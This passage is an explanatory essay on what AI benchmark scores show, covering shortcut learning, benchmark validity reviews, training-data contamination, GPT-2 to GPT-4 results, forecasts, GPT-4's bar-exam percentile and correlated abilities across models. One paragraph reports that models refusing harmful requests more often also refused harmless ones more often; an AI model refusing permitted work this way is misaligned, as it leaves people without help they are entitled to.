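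The shortcut experiments showed that a particular program had got its score without much reading. They did not establish what the same training methods could achieve with larger networks and more text, so they did not justify long-term forecasts. Matt Gardner of the Allen Institute made a more limited claim in a 2019 talk, saying that the reading benchmarks of the time were insufficient to convince a reasonable researcher that machines could read. Later progress does not affect that judgement, because it was about the tests. Linzen also left the matter open in Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, where he wondered how far the models understood language and how far they were "picking up weird tricks that happen to work".

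The GLUE results were better evidence for the claim about the method than for any claim about understanding. BERT was a single network trained on ordinary text that could be adapted to nine different tasks with modest extra training. Today's language models also begin by learning to predict words. An observer in 2019 could have ignored the human baseline and correctly concluded that this kind of training would work on many more tasks.

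### Reviews of newer benchmarks

Researchers have since built hundreds of benchmarks for language models, many with the same faults. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 of them from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Most defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

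In their review, Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show that a test's validity depends on the conclusion people draw from it. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are more doubtful when people cite it as evidence of logical reasoning in general, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Wording that gives away the answer also persists. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that when language models write inference tests, a classifier can again guess many labels from only the second sentence of each pair. Nearly a third of the reviewed benchmarks included items that language models had generated.

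A different way to check validity is to compare how tests rank the same models. Two reasoning tests should produce similar rankings and agree less with knowledge tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for the main analysis. Reasoning tests often agreed with knowledge tests as closely as with each other. A model's rank on a "reasoning" test is therefore little evidence about reasoning in particular. This does not make the scores meaningless, since Desai and colleagues acknowledge that one general ability may explain many of them.

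Some safety tests had a more serious problem. One item in a test of social bias says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on this test correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that this is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. The method can also show that a test is valid. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and the tests of these two behaviours clearly measured different things.

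### Contamination

Contamination was a smaller problem for the first programs to pass the human baselines, because the test answers for SQuAD and GLUE were private. But BERT had trained on Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's paragraphs. That training may have given BERT some background knowledge, though it did not reveal the test answers.

The risk of test material appearing in training data grew when developers began to train on much of the web. In 2020 OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for such material. In every SQuAD 2.0 overlap that the team inspected, the training data contained the source paragraph but not the questions and answers. But the team found 132 Winograd schemas, about half of the standard set, in a slightly different format. GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the schemas that the search had not flagged, so memorization seems to have helped only a little.

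*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test items get into training data. Developers may collect the benchmark's own files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They may also train a model on exercises that closely resemble the test, or deliberately add test items to raise the model's score. Removing exact copies is not enough, because a paraphrase or translation can also reveal the answer.

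*MMBench-Live* (2026) cites a finding by the developers of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, that over 16% of the items in MMLU, a collection of exam questions on dozens of subjects, were contaminated. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 16% of the test and can answer 60% of the other questions. It will score 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.60 = 66.4%, a gain of about 6 points. This is an upper limit for the example, since a model may not memorize every answer it has seen, but it is more than ten times DeBERTa's lead over people on SuperGLUE.

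Contamination has since worsened. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported tests of base models, which developers release before training them further as assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models could reproduce whole test questions and their reference answers, neither of which was in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for these items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

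## When rising language-model scores did signal broad ability

The programs that beat the human baselines on SQuAD and SuperGLUE had trained on many examples of each task. In the same years, OpenAI tested language models that it had not trained for any particular task. These models scored lower and rarely beat people at anything. But observers who took their scores as a sign that one system could eventually do a very wide range of work were largely right, although the same conclusion had been wrong about Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo.

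### GPT-2 and the idea of learning tasks from text

Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They described the AI systems of the time as "narrow experts" rather than "competent generalists", and suspected that this was largely because researchers tended to train each system on a single task.

A language model estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the words before it. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of a whole text (the bar means "given"):

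P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Training adjusts a language model to assign higher probability to text that people wrote. OpenAI trained GPT-2 this way on about 8 million web pages, some of which contained examples of useful tasks. On one page, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and that it sounds better in French, and the word "parfum" follows. A model that can translate will predict that word better than one that cannot. Radford and colleagues thought that a large enough model would learn many tasks this way, because each helps it predict some of the text.

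OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-2 without training it further and indicated the task only through its input text. To get a summary of a news article, for example, they added "TL;DR:" after the article. This stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online put it before summaries. In the table, BLEU and ROUGE scores measure how much wording a text shares with versions written by people.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
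|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (F1) | 55 | People: 89 |
| Winograd schemas | 70.7% | Guessing: 50% |
| Translating French into English (BLEU) | 11.5 | Best system trained without paired translations: 33.5 |
| Summarising news articles (ROUGE) | 21.4 | Three random sentences from the article: 21.0 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 4.1% | Systems that look up documents: 30–50% |

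Most of these scores would be poor for a program built for the task, but they were interesting because the same model had produced all of them. When the team left out "TL;DR:", the summary score fell by 6.4 points, so the model was responding to a hint about what to do. The translation result surprised the team because they had deliberately removed non-English pages, and only a little French remained. Size also mattered, since the largest version correctly answered 5.3 times as many factual questions as the smallest.

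The team made modest claims about GPT-2. They noticed that it often answered a "who" question by giving a name from the passage, a shortcut much like those that had misled earlier reading programs. They called its performance "far from use-able" in practice, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) claimed only "rudimentary" reading comprehension, translation and summarisation.

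### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which was over 100 times as many as GPT-2. They tested it mainly by few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples of a task into the text that the model is to continue. One of their illustrations looks like this:

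> Translate English to French:
> sea otter => loutre de mer
> peppermint => menthe poivrée
> cheese =>

A model that has picked up the pattern will continue with "fromage". The model's parameters don't change, and to switch tasks, a user writes different examples. But BERT needed fine-tuning, in which engineers adjust the parameters, typically with thousands of examples, and end up with a separate copy of the model for each task. GPT-3's prompts usually contained between 10 and 100 examples. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples.

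GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several on the passage questions where GPT-2 had scored 55. It answered 71.2% of trivia questions from memory, matching or beating models fine-tuned for the task. It got 80% of three-digit additions right. People who tried to tell its short news articles from real ones were right only about 52% of the time. But it did badly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same sense in two sentences.

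GPT-3 seems to have been doing arithmetic, though imperfectly, and not just recalling sums from its training data. The team searched that data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found fewer than 1% of them. Many of the wrong answers also looked like calculation errors, such as failing to carry a one.

Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions and averaged each model's results over 42 benchmarks. Performance rose steadily with size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. Larger models were therefore better at picking up a task from a prompt. This is close to what McCarthy had meant by intelligence, the ability to cope with tasks nobody had prepared the machine for.

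### The case for a path to general intelligence

As early as February 2019, the blogger Scott Alexander called GPT-2 a step toward general intelligence because it had acquired abilities its makers had not specifically trained it for. The first-step objection targets claims of this kind, but Alexander's reason did not apply to Deep Blue, which had only the abilities its makers had aimed for.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the fullest case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Its central evidence was a regularity in how well language models predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and for models like GPT-3 it roughly followed a formula:

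loss = 2.57 × C<sup>−0.048</sup>

The amount of computing used in training, C, is measured in units of a quadrillion operations a second for one day. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computing would give 1.24, or 28% less. Gwern argued that removing the remaining errors would require understanding. For example, a model that fails to track whether a character is dead will predict the rest of the story badly.

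The formula predicts the loss but not which abilities will appear at a given loss. Gwern's answer to the question of what larger models would learn was "I don't know." The essay also said the idea might have failed if learning to reason from text had required more text than exists, or if the models had stopped improving at a poor level.

The main conclusion has held up well, since larger models did gain many new abilities. The essay was wrong about how other organisations would react. It said it was unlikely that many would change their research approach, much less start an arms race, but within three years several large companies were competing to build such models. Scale was also not the only cause of later progress, because developers went on to train models with human feedback and on problems whose answers a computer could check. The record therefore does not show that predicting more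 text would have been enough.

In March 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. They tried to find tasks where memorised answers would be little help, such as drawing a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams. The model did well in mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and they concluded that it could reasonably be considered an early, incomplete version of a general AI. They also reported that it planned poorly because it wrote its answers word by word and could not go back.

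Outsiders could not repeat these tests exactly, because the team had used an unreleased version of the model and OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. But the claim about breadth proved correct, as GPT-4's successors do useful work in all of those fields. Reasoning models have since reduced the weakness in planning. It is harder to judge whether GPT-4 was an early general AI, because that depends on the definition of general AI.

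### The case that the models only imitated text

Gary Marcus, among the best-known critics, granted in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* that GPT-2 could be astonishing. Given "I grew up in Rome", it continued with a line about speaking fluent Italian. But when he described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, it gave the total as five. He concluded that the model predicted words without understanding the situations they described, and that researchers should consider investing in different approaches.

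A chess experiment from the same month fits his description. A programmer had further trained GPT-2 on written records of games, and Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) invited readers to discuss its play. One reader suspected that it stayed competitive by memorising common sequences of moves. Alexander, who wrote the blog, did better against it than he had expected. Gwern attributed this to Alexander playing so badly that the game went beyond anything the model had trained on.

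Marcus was right about GPT-2, but his examples were weaker evidence about the approach behind it. Larger models trained in much the same way soon answered questions like the one about the trophies.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more fundamental argument in 2020. They held that meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, so a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much it reads. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepted that this follows from some common definitions of meaning, but pointed out that it gives no basis for predicting how well such a system will do on tasks that involve only text. A translation program might build a detailed internal model of the world from text alone and use it to interpret every sentence, and by such a definition it would still not be using meaning.

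Bender and Koller made one testable prediction, that any pure language model would fail at problems like completing "Three plus five equals", as GPT-2 had. GPT-3's results on sums, published the same year, refuted this. Their argument about meaning survives because no test score could count against it, much as Searle's view of consciousness survived Deep Blue. Test scores also can't refute the description "stochastic parrots", which Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. It is defensible, but people who inferred from it that such systems would never do much useful work were mistaken.

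### Underclaiming

Bowman had helped build GLUE and SuperGLUE, so he knew how easily a high score could mislead. By 2021 he was worried about the opposite error, making the best systems seem less capable than they were, which he called underclaiming. He acknowledged that hype was still a serious problem but thought researchers were overcorrecting for it.

Bowman's clearest example is the experiment in which Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to SQuAD paragraphs. The best program they tested in 2017 had an F1 score of 50 on these paragraphs. XLNet, a model from 2019, scored 77. Yet researchers continued to cite the 2017 result as if it described "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. Readers of this literature would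 have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

Bowman also criticized tests that researchers build by collecting questions a particular model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 99% of questions correctly and someone makes a test from the other 1%. The model will score zero on it, and very similar models may too, but these scores are almost useless for judging their ability. Researchers could even build such a test on which a careful person would score zero, since people disagree about some answers.

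He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He did not ask the same of people reporting successes, because developers try to carry successes, but not failures, over to the next model. He also warned that playing down a system's abilities could backfire. A company that can see its system working will have little reason to trust a critic who says the system cannot understand language, even when the same critic correctly warns that the system is doing harm.

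Hofstadter was a prominent sceptic who changed his mind. In June 2022 he published some of GPT-3's replies to absurd questions, including "October 2016" as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. A year later, after GPT-4, he told an interviewer that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that a machine approaching the human mind was hundreds of years away, and he now feared that AI would soon leave humanity behind. GPT-4 had not met his 1996 standard of producing music or literature of artistic quality, and that same summer he complained that its imitation of his prose was nothing like him. His reversal was therefore more about how far and how fast such systems might advance than about the quality of their writing at the time.

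### Forecasts that can be scored

Opinions like these are hard to grade, but some people also predicted numbers. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks. One was MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and another was MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions that require a written answer. The other two tested the recognition of actions in videos and of images that someone had altered to fool the program. Professional forecasters on the site Hypermind made these predictions for June 2022:

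| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The forecasters had also given ranges they thought 90% likely to contain the result, and the MATH and MMLU results fell outside them. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and he was astonished that the forecasters predicted about 52% by 2025. AI almost reached that level three years early, on the day the 2022 forecasts came due.

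Of the two large errors, the one on MMLU is better evidence of broad ability. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on a large amount of extra mathematical text, so part of the gain came from specialisation. Gains on MMLU came more from general improvements. Steinhardt notes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that GPT-4 set the next MMLU record with five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

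Hypermind's forecasters underestimated the MMLU score again in 2023, but others had learned from the first round. Steinhardt published his forecasts, with his reasons, in July 2022. The MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below the middle of his range, and the MMLU result was slightly above the middle. He had expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from larger models, and it did. By January 2025 the best MATH score was 94.8%, according to the result of Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

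A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability they gave to the AI results that later occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
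|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Later AI forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close, though scores on a cybersecurity test rose 20 points more than expected.

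Such errors show that scores rose faster than people expected, but not necessarily that ability did. Some of the gain could have come from contamination or from training aimed at the tests. But the Olympiad result, which forecasters found least likely, cannot have come from memorising the problems, because they are new every year. In July 2026 several AI systems solved every Olympiad problem, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

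### GPT-4 and the bar exam

People can misread a model's score even when the model is broadly capable. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives the score as 297, while the highest pass mark in any state was 273.

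The exam's administrators do not publish percentiles, so the figure had to come from somewhere else. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, found that it matched charts from a February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower than others. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's percentile against several groups:

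| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July test takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| People taking it for the first time | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 48 | 69 | 15 |

He assumed that first-time takers' scores, which averaged 287.6, follow a bell curve, and he worked out the spread from the share who passed in New York. GPT-4's reported score of 298 was 10.4 points above the average, or about a third of a standard deviation, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

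He also doubted the essay score. The researchers who marked the essays had not trained as bar examiners, and they compared the essays with examples of good answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guide. He replicated the multiple-choice score but found that it depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right with a bare instruction and 79.5% with worked examples and a tailored prompt. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

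The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Both sides agree that GPT-4 passed, since it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark and only very large errors in the essay marks could erase that margin. GPT-4 also improved on the previous model. Martínez put GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, while GPT-4 scored above the middle, although nobody had built it for law.

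Passing the bar exam was much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could work as a lawyer. The exam covers general principles, not the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions are unlike lawyers' daily work. The essays are closer to that work, and GPT-4 did worst on them. People take the exam without books, while GPT-4 had trained on a huge amount of text that probably included much of the relevant law. Employers can assume that a person who passes also has many skills the exam does not test, usually after three years at law school, but they could not assume the same of GPT-4.

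### How this evidence differed from a game victory

The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers supported a claim of breadth better than any game victory had, and a careful reader could have seen this at the time. A single set of parameters produced all of GPT-3's few-shot results. A user could switch GPT-3 from translation to arithmetic by changing the prompt, whereas DeepMind had to train separate copies of AlphaZero for Go and chess. OpenAI's researchers also designed some tasks, such as using an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once, to be unlikely to appear in the training data.

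When one program does well on many unlike tests, a narrow explanation becomes less likely. Suppose a program without broad ability has a 50% chance of doing well on any one test by a shortcut. If five unlike tests each need a different shortcut, its chance of doing well on all five is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. A good result on one test can at most double the odds that the program has broad ability, while good results on all five can multiply them by up to 32. The real figure would be lower, because a huge collection of web text may supply many shortcuts at once. Five wins by five purpose-built programs would not raise the odds for any one of them in this way.

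The scores also improved together as OpenAI enlarged the model, without changes aimed at particular tests. More hardware had made Deep Blue better only at chess, whereas enlarging GPT-3 improved translation, trivia and arithmetic, so there was reason to expect that a still larger model would be better at other things as well. This evidence applied only to tasks that people can set and answer in text, and gave little reason to expect progress in driving a car or folding laundry.

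Scoring above humans on a benchmark was not a sign of broad ability. GPT-3 averaged about 72 on SuperGLUE, far below the human baseline. DeBERTa passed that baseline seven months later, but it needed fine-tuning for each task, which GPT-3 did not. An observer who looked only for human-level scores would have picked DeBERTa as the more important system.

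## Why people expect machine abilities to go together as human ones do

Many of the mistaken conclusions about Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo relied on the assumption that whatever can do one hard thing can probably do others. This assumption is well supported for humans. Experiments show that people also apply much of it to AI systems, where it holds in some respects and fails badly in others.

### The general factor in people

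In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how well schoolchildren did in different subjects. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match (negative values mean that one falls as the other rises). Every pair of subjects had a positive correlation, even mathematics and music. The table shows four of his six subjects:

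| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Music | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| English | 0.78 | – | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | – | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – | 0.65 |

Spearman supposed that every score combines a general factor, which affects all subjects, with something specific to the subject:

score = loading × general factor + specific part

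A subject's loading is how strongly it depends on the general factor. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two subjects should equal the product of their loadings. For classics and music this gives 0.96 × 0.65 = 0.62, close to the 0.63 in the table.

Later research has found the same pattern in many countries. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) estimate that human mental tests have an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, and that the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, someone at the 98th percentile on one test has about an 88% chance of being above average on the other. A person who achieves something hard is therefore more likely to have other abilities.

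The correlations do not prove that people have a single faculty of intelligence. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates the well-established statistical pattern from the disputed theory that one mental capacity causes it. Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern could arise without any such capacity. If the mind has 100 small independent units and each test draws on a random half of them, two tests will share about 25 of their 50 units, which produces a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. This is about what psychologists observe, although none of the units is a general ability.

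The general factor also describes only how people differ from one another. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend, pick up a cup and follow small talk, so these abilities hardly vary and contribute almost nothing to the correlations. We take them for granted in a chess champion because the champion is human, and we expect the champion to be cleverer than average because of the correlations, but neither reason applies to Deep Blue.

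### How people generalise from a model's answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what they call the human generalization function, the way people reason from answers they have seen to answers they have not. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then could revise their estimate after seeing how a model had answered a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects from mathematics to law.

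For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The team trained a program to predict when they would. It predicted that people would generalise from a chemistry question to one about metabolism, but not from a question about a television sitcom to one about arithmetic. It also predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). People therefore seem to expect a model's abilities to cluster as a person's do, rather than assuming that a model with one ability has every other.

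Vafa and colleagues give an example of how this can make a more capable model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus will give it only arithmetic questions, and it will answer them all correctly. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided among them, a third of its answers will be wrong.

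Real models had gaps of this kind. Llama-2 worked out which position a football player held after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem. The team also compared eight models with the predicted human beliefs. GPT-4 matched them best for users willing to rely on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right, but came last for users who required 99% confidence, and so counted a wrong answer 99 times as heavily as a right one. It was more capable than the others, but its successes made people too confident about questions it would get wrong.

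This last result needs some caution because the scores were close. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, a much smaller one, scored 0.392. The beliefs were also the prediction program's estimates, based on how people had judged unnamed models, rather than reports from people who had used GPT-4.

### Projecting human difficulty

When we learn that someone has failed an easy task, we think less of their ability than if they had failed a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge AI the same way. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, while people averaged 67%. But its success was almost unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. It failed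 about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including some that nearly everyone could solve.

The researchers then paid participants for accurate predictions. One group of 911 predicted ChatGPT's performance, and another of 222 predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT, like the person, to do worse on problems that are harder for humans. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, expected success fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 for the person. Participants overestimated ChatGPT's performance on the easiest problems and underestimated it on the hardest.

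People also treated success at a problem humans find hard as better evidence of ability than success at one humans find easy, even though human difficulty barely predicted what ChatGPT could do. After learning that ChatGPT had solved one problem, participants raised their estimate for another by about 1.6 points more for every 10 points of difficulty in the solved problem. Observers made the same inference from chess and Go.

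To see what the mistake costs, Dreyfuss and Raux let people assign problems to a human or to an AI. On one set, which people found easy, humans had a 78% success rate and the AI 66%. On the other set, humans managed 23% and the AI again 66%. After 60 practice rounds with feedback, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The expected results were:

| Choice | Correct answers out of 20 |
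|---|---|
| Humans for the easy set, AI for the hard set | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| Humans for everything | 10.1 |

When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants used it for everything and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% made the best choice. The difference suggests that a humanlike presentation encourages people to reason about a machine as they would about a person. The percentages do not show how often people overuse AI in ordinary work, because the researchers chose success rates that would make overuse likely.

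The same habit can make people reject a useful system. In a field experiment, about 900 current or expectant parents saw mistakes by a parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. The answers they saw were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the less human mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones.

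Dreyfuss and Raux regard projection as something that can be reasonable at first, since human difficulty is a natural guess for someone who knows little about how a language model works. Projection becomes a mistake when people keep relying on human difficulty after seeing evidence that it does not predict what the machine can do.

### Newer experiments

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 people to estimate how well an AI or another person would answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Participants expected the AI to do better overall and to vary less from topic to topic than a person would. On this evidence, people may assume that abilities go together even more strongly in machines than in humans.

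In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people judge one AI system across unrelated tasks. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and its accuracy differed between tasks. Participants who ended one task believing the AI to be 10 points more accurate began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would judge the AI separately on each task. That seems too strict, because a user who doesn't know how well a system will do on a new task can reasonably learn something from the last one if performance on the two is related.

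The study closest to replicating the result about easy mistakes did not confirm it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. The mistakes were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid 27 cents on average after one mistake and 21 cents after five. But the average bid was 23 cents after easy mistakes and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

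Easy mistakes did slightly lower participants' stated expectations of AI, so some projection remained. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an unusual pattern of mistakes if they can see what it is. In their experiment, the mistakes always fell at one end of the range of difficulty, which made the pattern fairly easy to notice. They compare this to a calculator, which doesn't confuse people by being superhuman at arithmetic but unable to hold a conversation, because they know what calculators do.

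### Do language models' abilities go together?

The assumption would be harmless if machine abilities did go together. Researchers have checked this by analysing language models' test scores as they would people's scores on mental tests. Ilić and Gignac compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, history and medicine. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, higher than in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found a lower average of 0.56.

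Several researchers have also measured how much of the variation in scores a single factor can account for:

| Test takers | Number of tests | Share due to one factor |
|---|---|---|
| People, in typical studies | varies | 40–50% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 66% |
| 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 | 90% |

The analysis of 156 models comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). All three percentages are higher than the human figure, though they are not strictly comparable because the methods and tests differ. A model that beats other models on one of these tests will usually beat them on the rest. This gives some support to people who use a model's performance on one task to predict its performance on another.

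AI models' scores on different tests correlate partly because the tests resemble each other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its result as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. None of Ilić and Gignac's tests involved spatial ability, a standard part of human intelligence testing. Their tests were also long, some with over a thousand questions, so chance affected the scores less than it would in a test short enough for a person to finish. The average correlation among their six shortest tests was 0.63.

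### What the common factor may reflect

A common factor can appear because something outside the abilities improves them all. Wealthy schools often have both better libraries and better sports halls, so the two correlate across schools, but buying books doesn't improve the sports hall. A company with a larger budget can train a larger model on more legal text, mathematics and computer code. The model may then improve in all three subjects, even if what it learns in one doesn't help it in another.

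Some evidence supports this explanation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor and its number of parameters, so size alone could account for about 29% of the variation in that factor (0.54 squared). Krakauer adds that models train on much of the same text and that companies aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Release date also matters, since newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the share of variation due to one factor fell from 90% to 77%.

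Most of the common factor remained after this adjustment, so newer models being better does not fully explain it. But models released in the same month can still differ enormously in size and training, and the adjustment does not account for those differences. The data do not show how much of the remaining factor reflects a shared ability to reason and how much reflects effective spending on size and training.

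The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when companies began to offer reasoning models. The second group had four models with complete scores, so this is weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised.

Even a perfect common factor among models says nothing about how they compare with people. Suppose three models and a person take a law exam and a set of visual puzzles:

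| | Law exam | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 75% | 10% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 15% |
| Person | 70% | 95% |

Among the models, the correlation between the two tests is exactly 1. Someone who knew only Model 3's law score could correctly predict that it would be the best of the three at puzzles. But someone who expected Model 3 to beat the person at puzzles too would be wrong, because it scores 80 points lower. If every model's puzzle score rose by 80 points, Model 3 would match the person and the correlation would still be 1. Correlations depend on how scores vary within a group, not on how far one group is from another.

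### One scale for all models

If models' scores rise together, it is convenient to summarise them in one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, combines results from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method behind it, which resembles the way examiners compare students who took different exams. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−s(C − D)</sup>)

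C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If s is 1, a model whose capability is two units above the difficulty should score 88%. Results from models tested on several benchmarks show which benchmarks are harder, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

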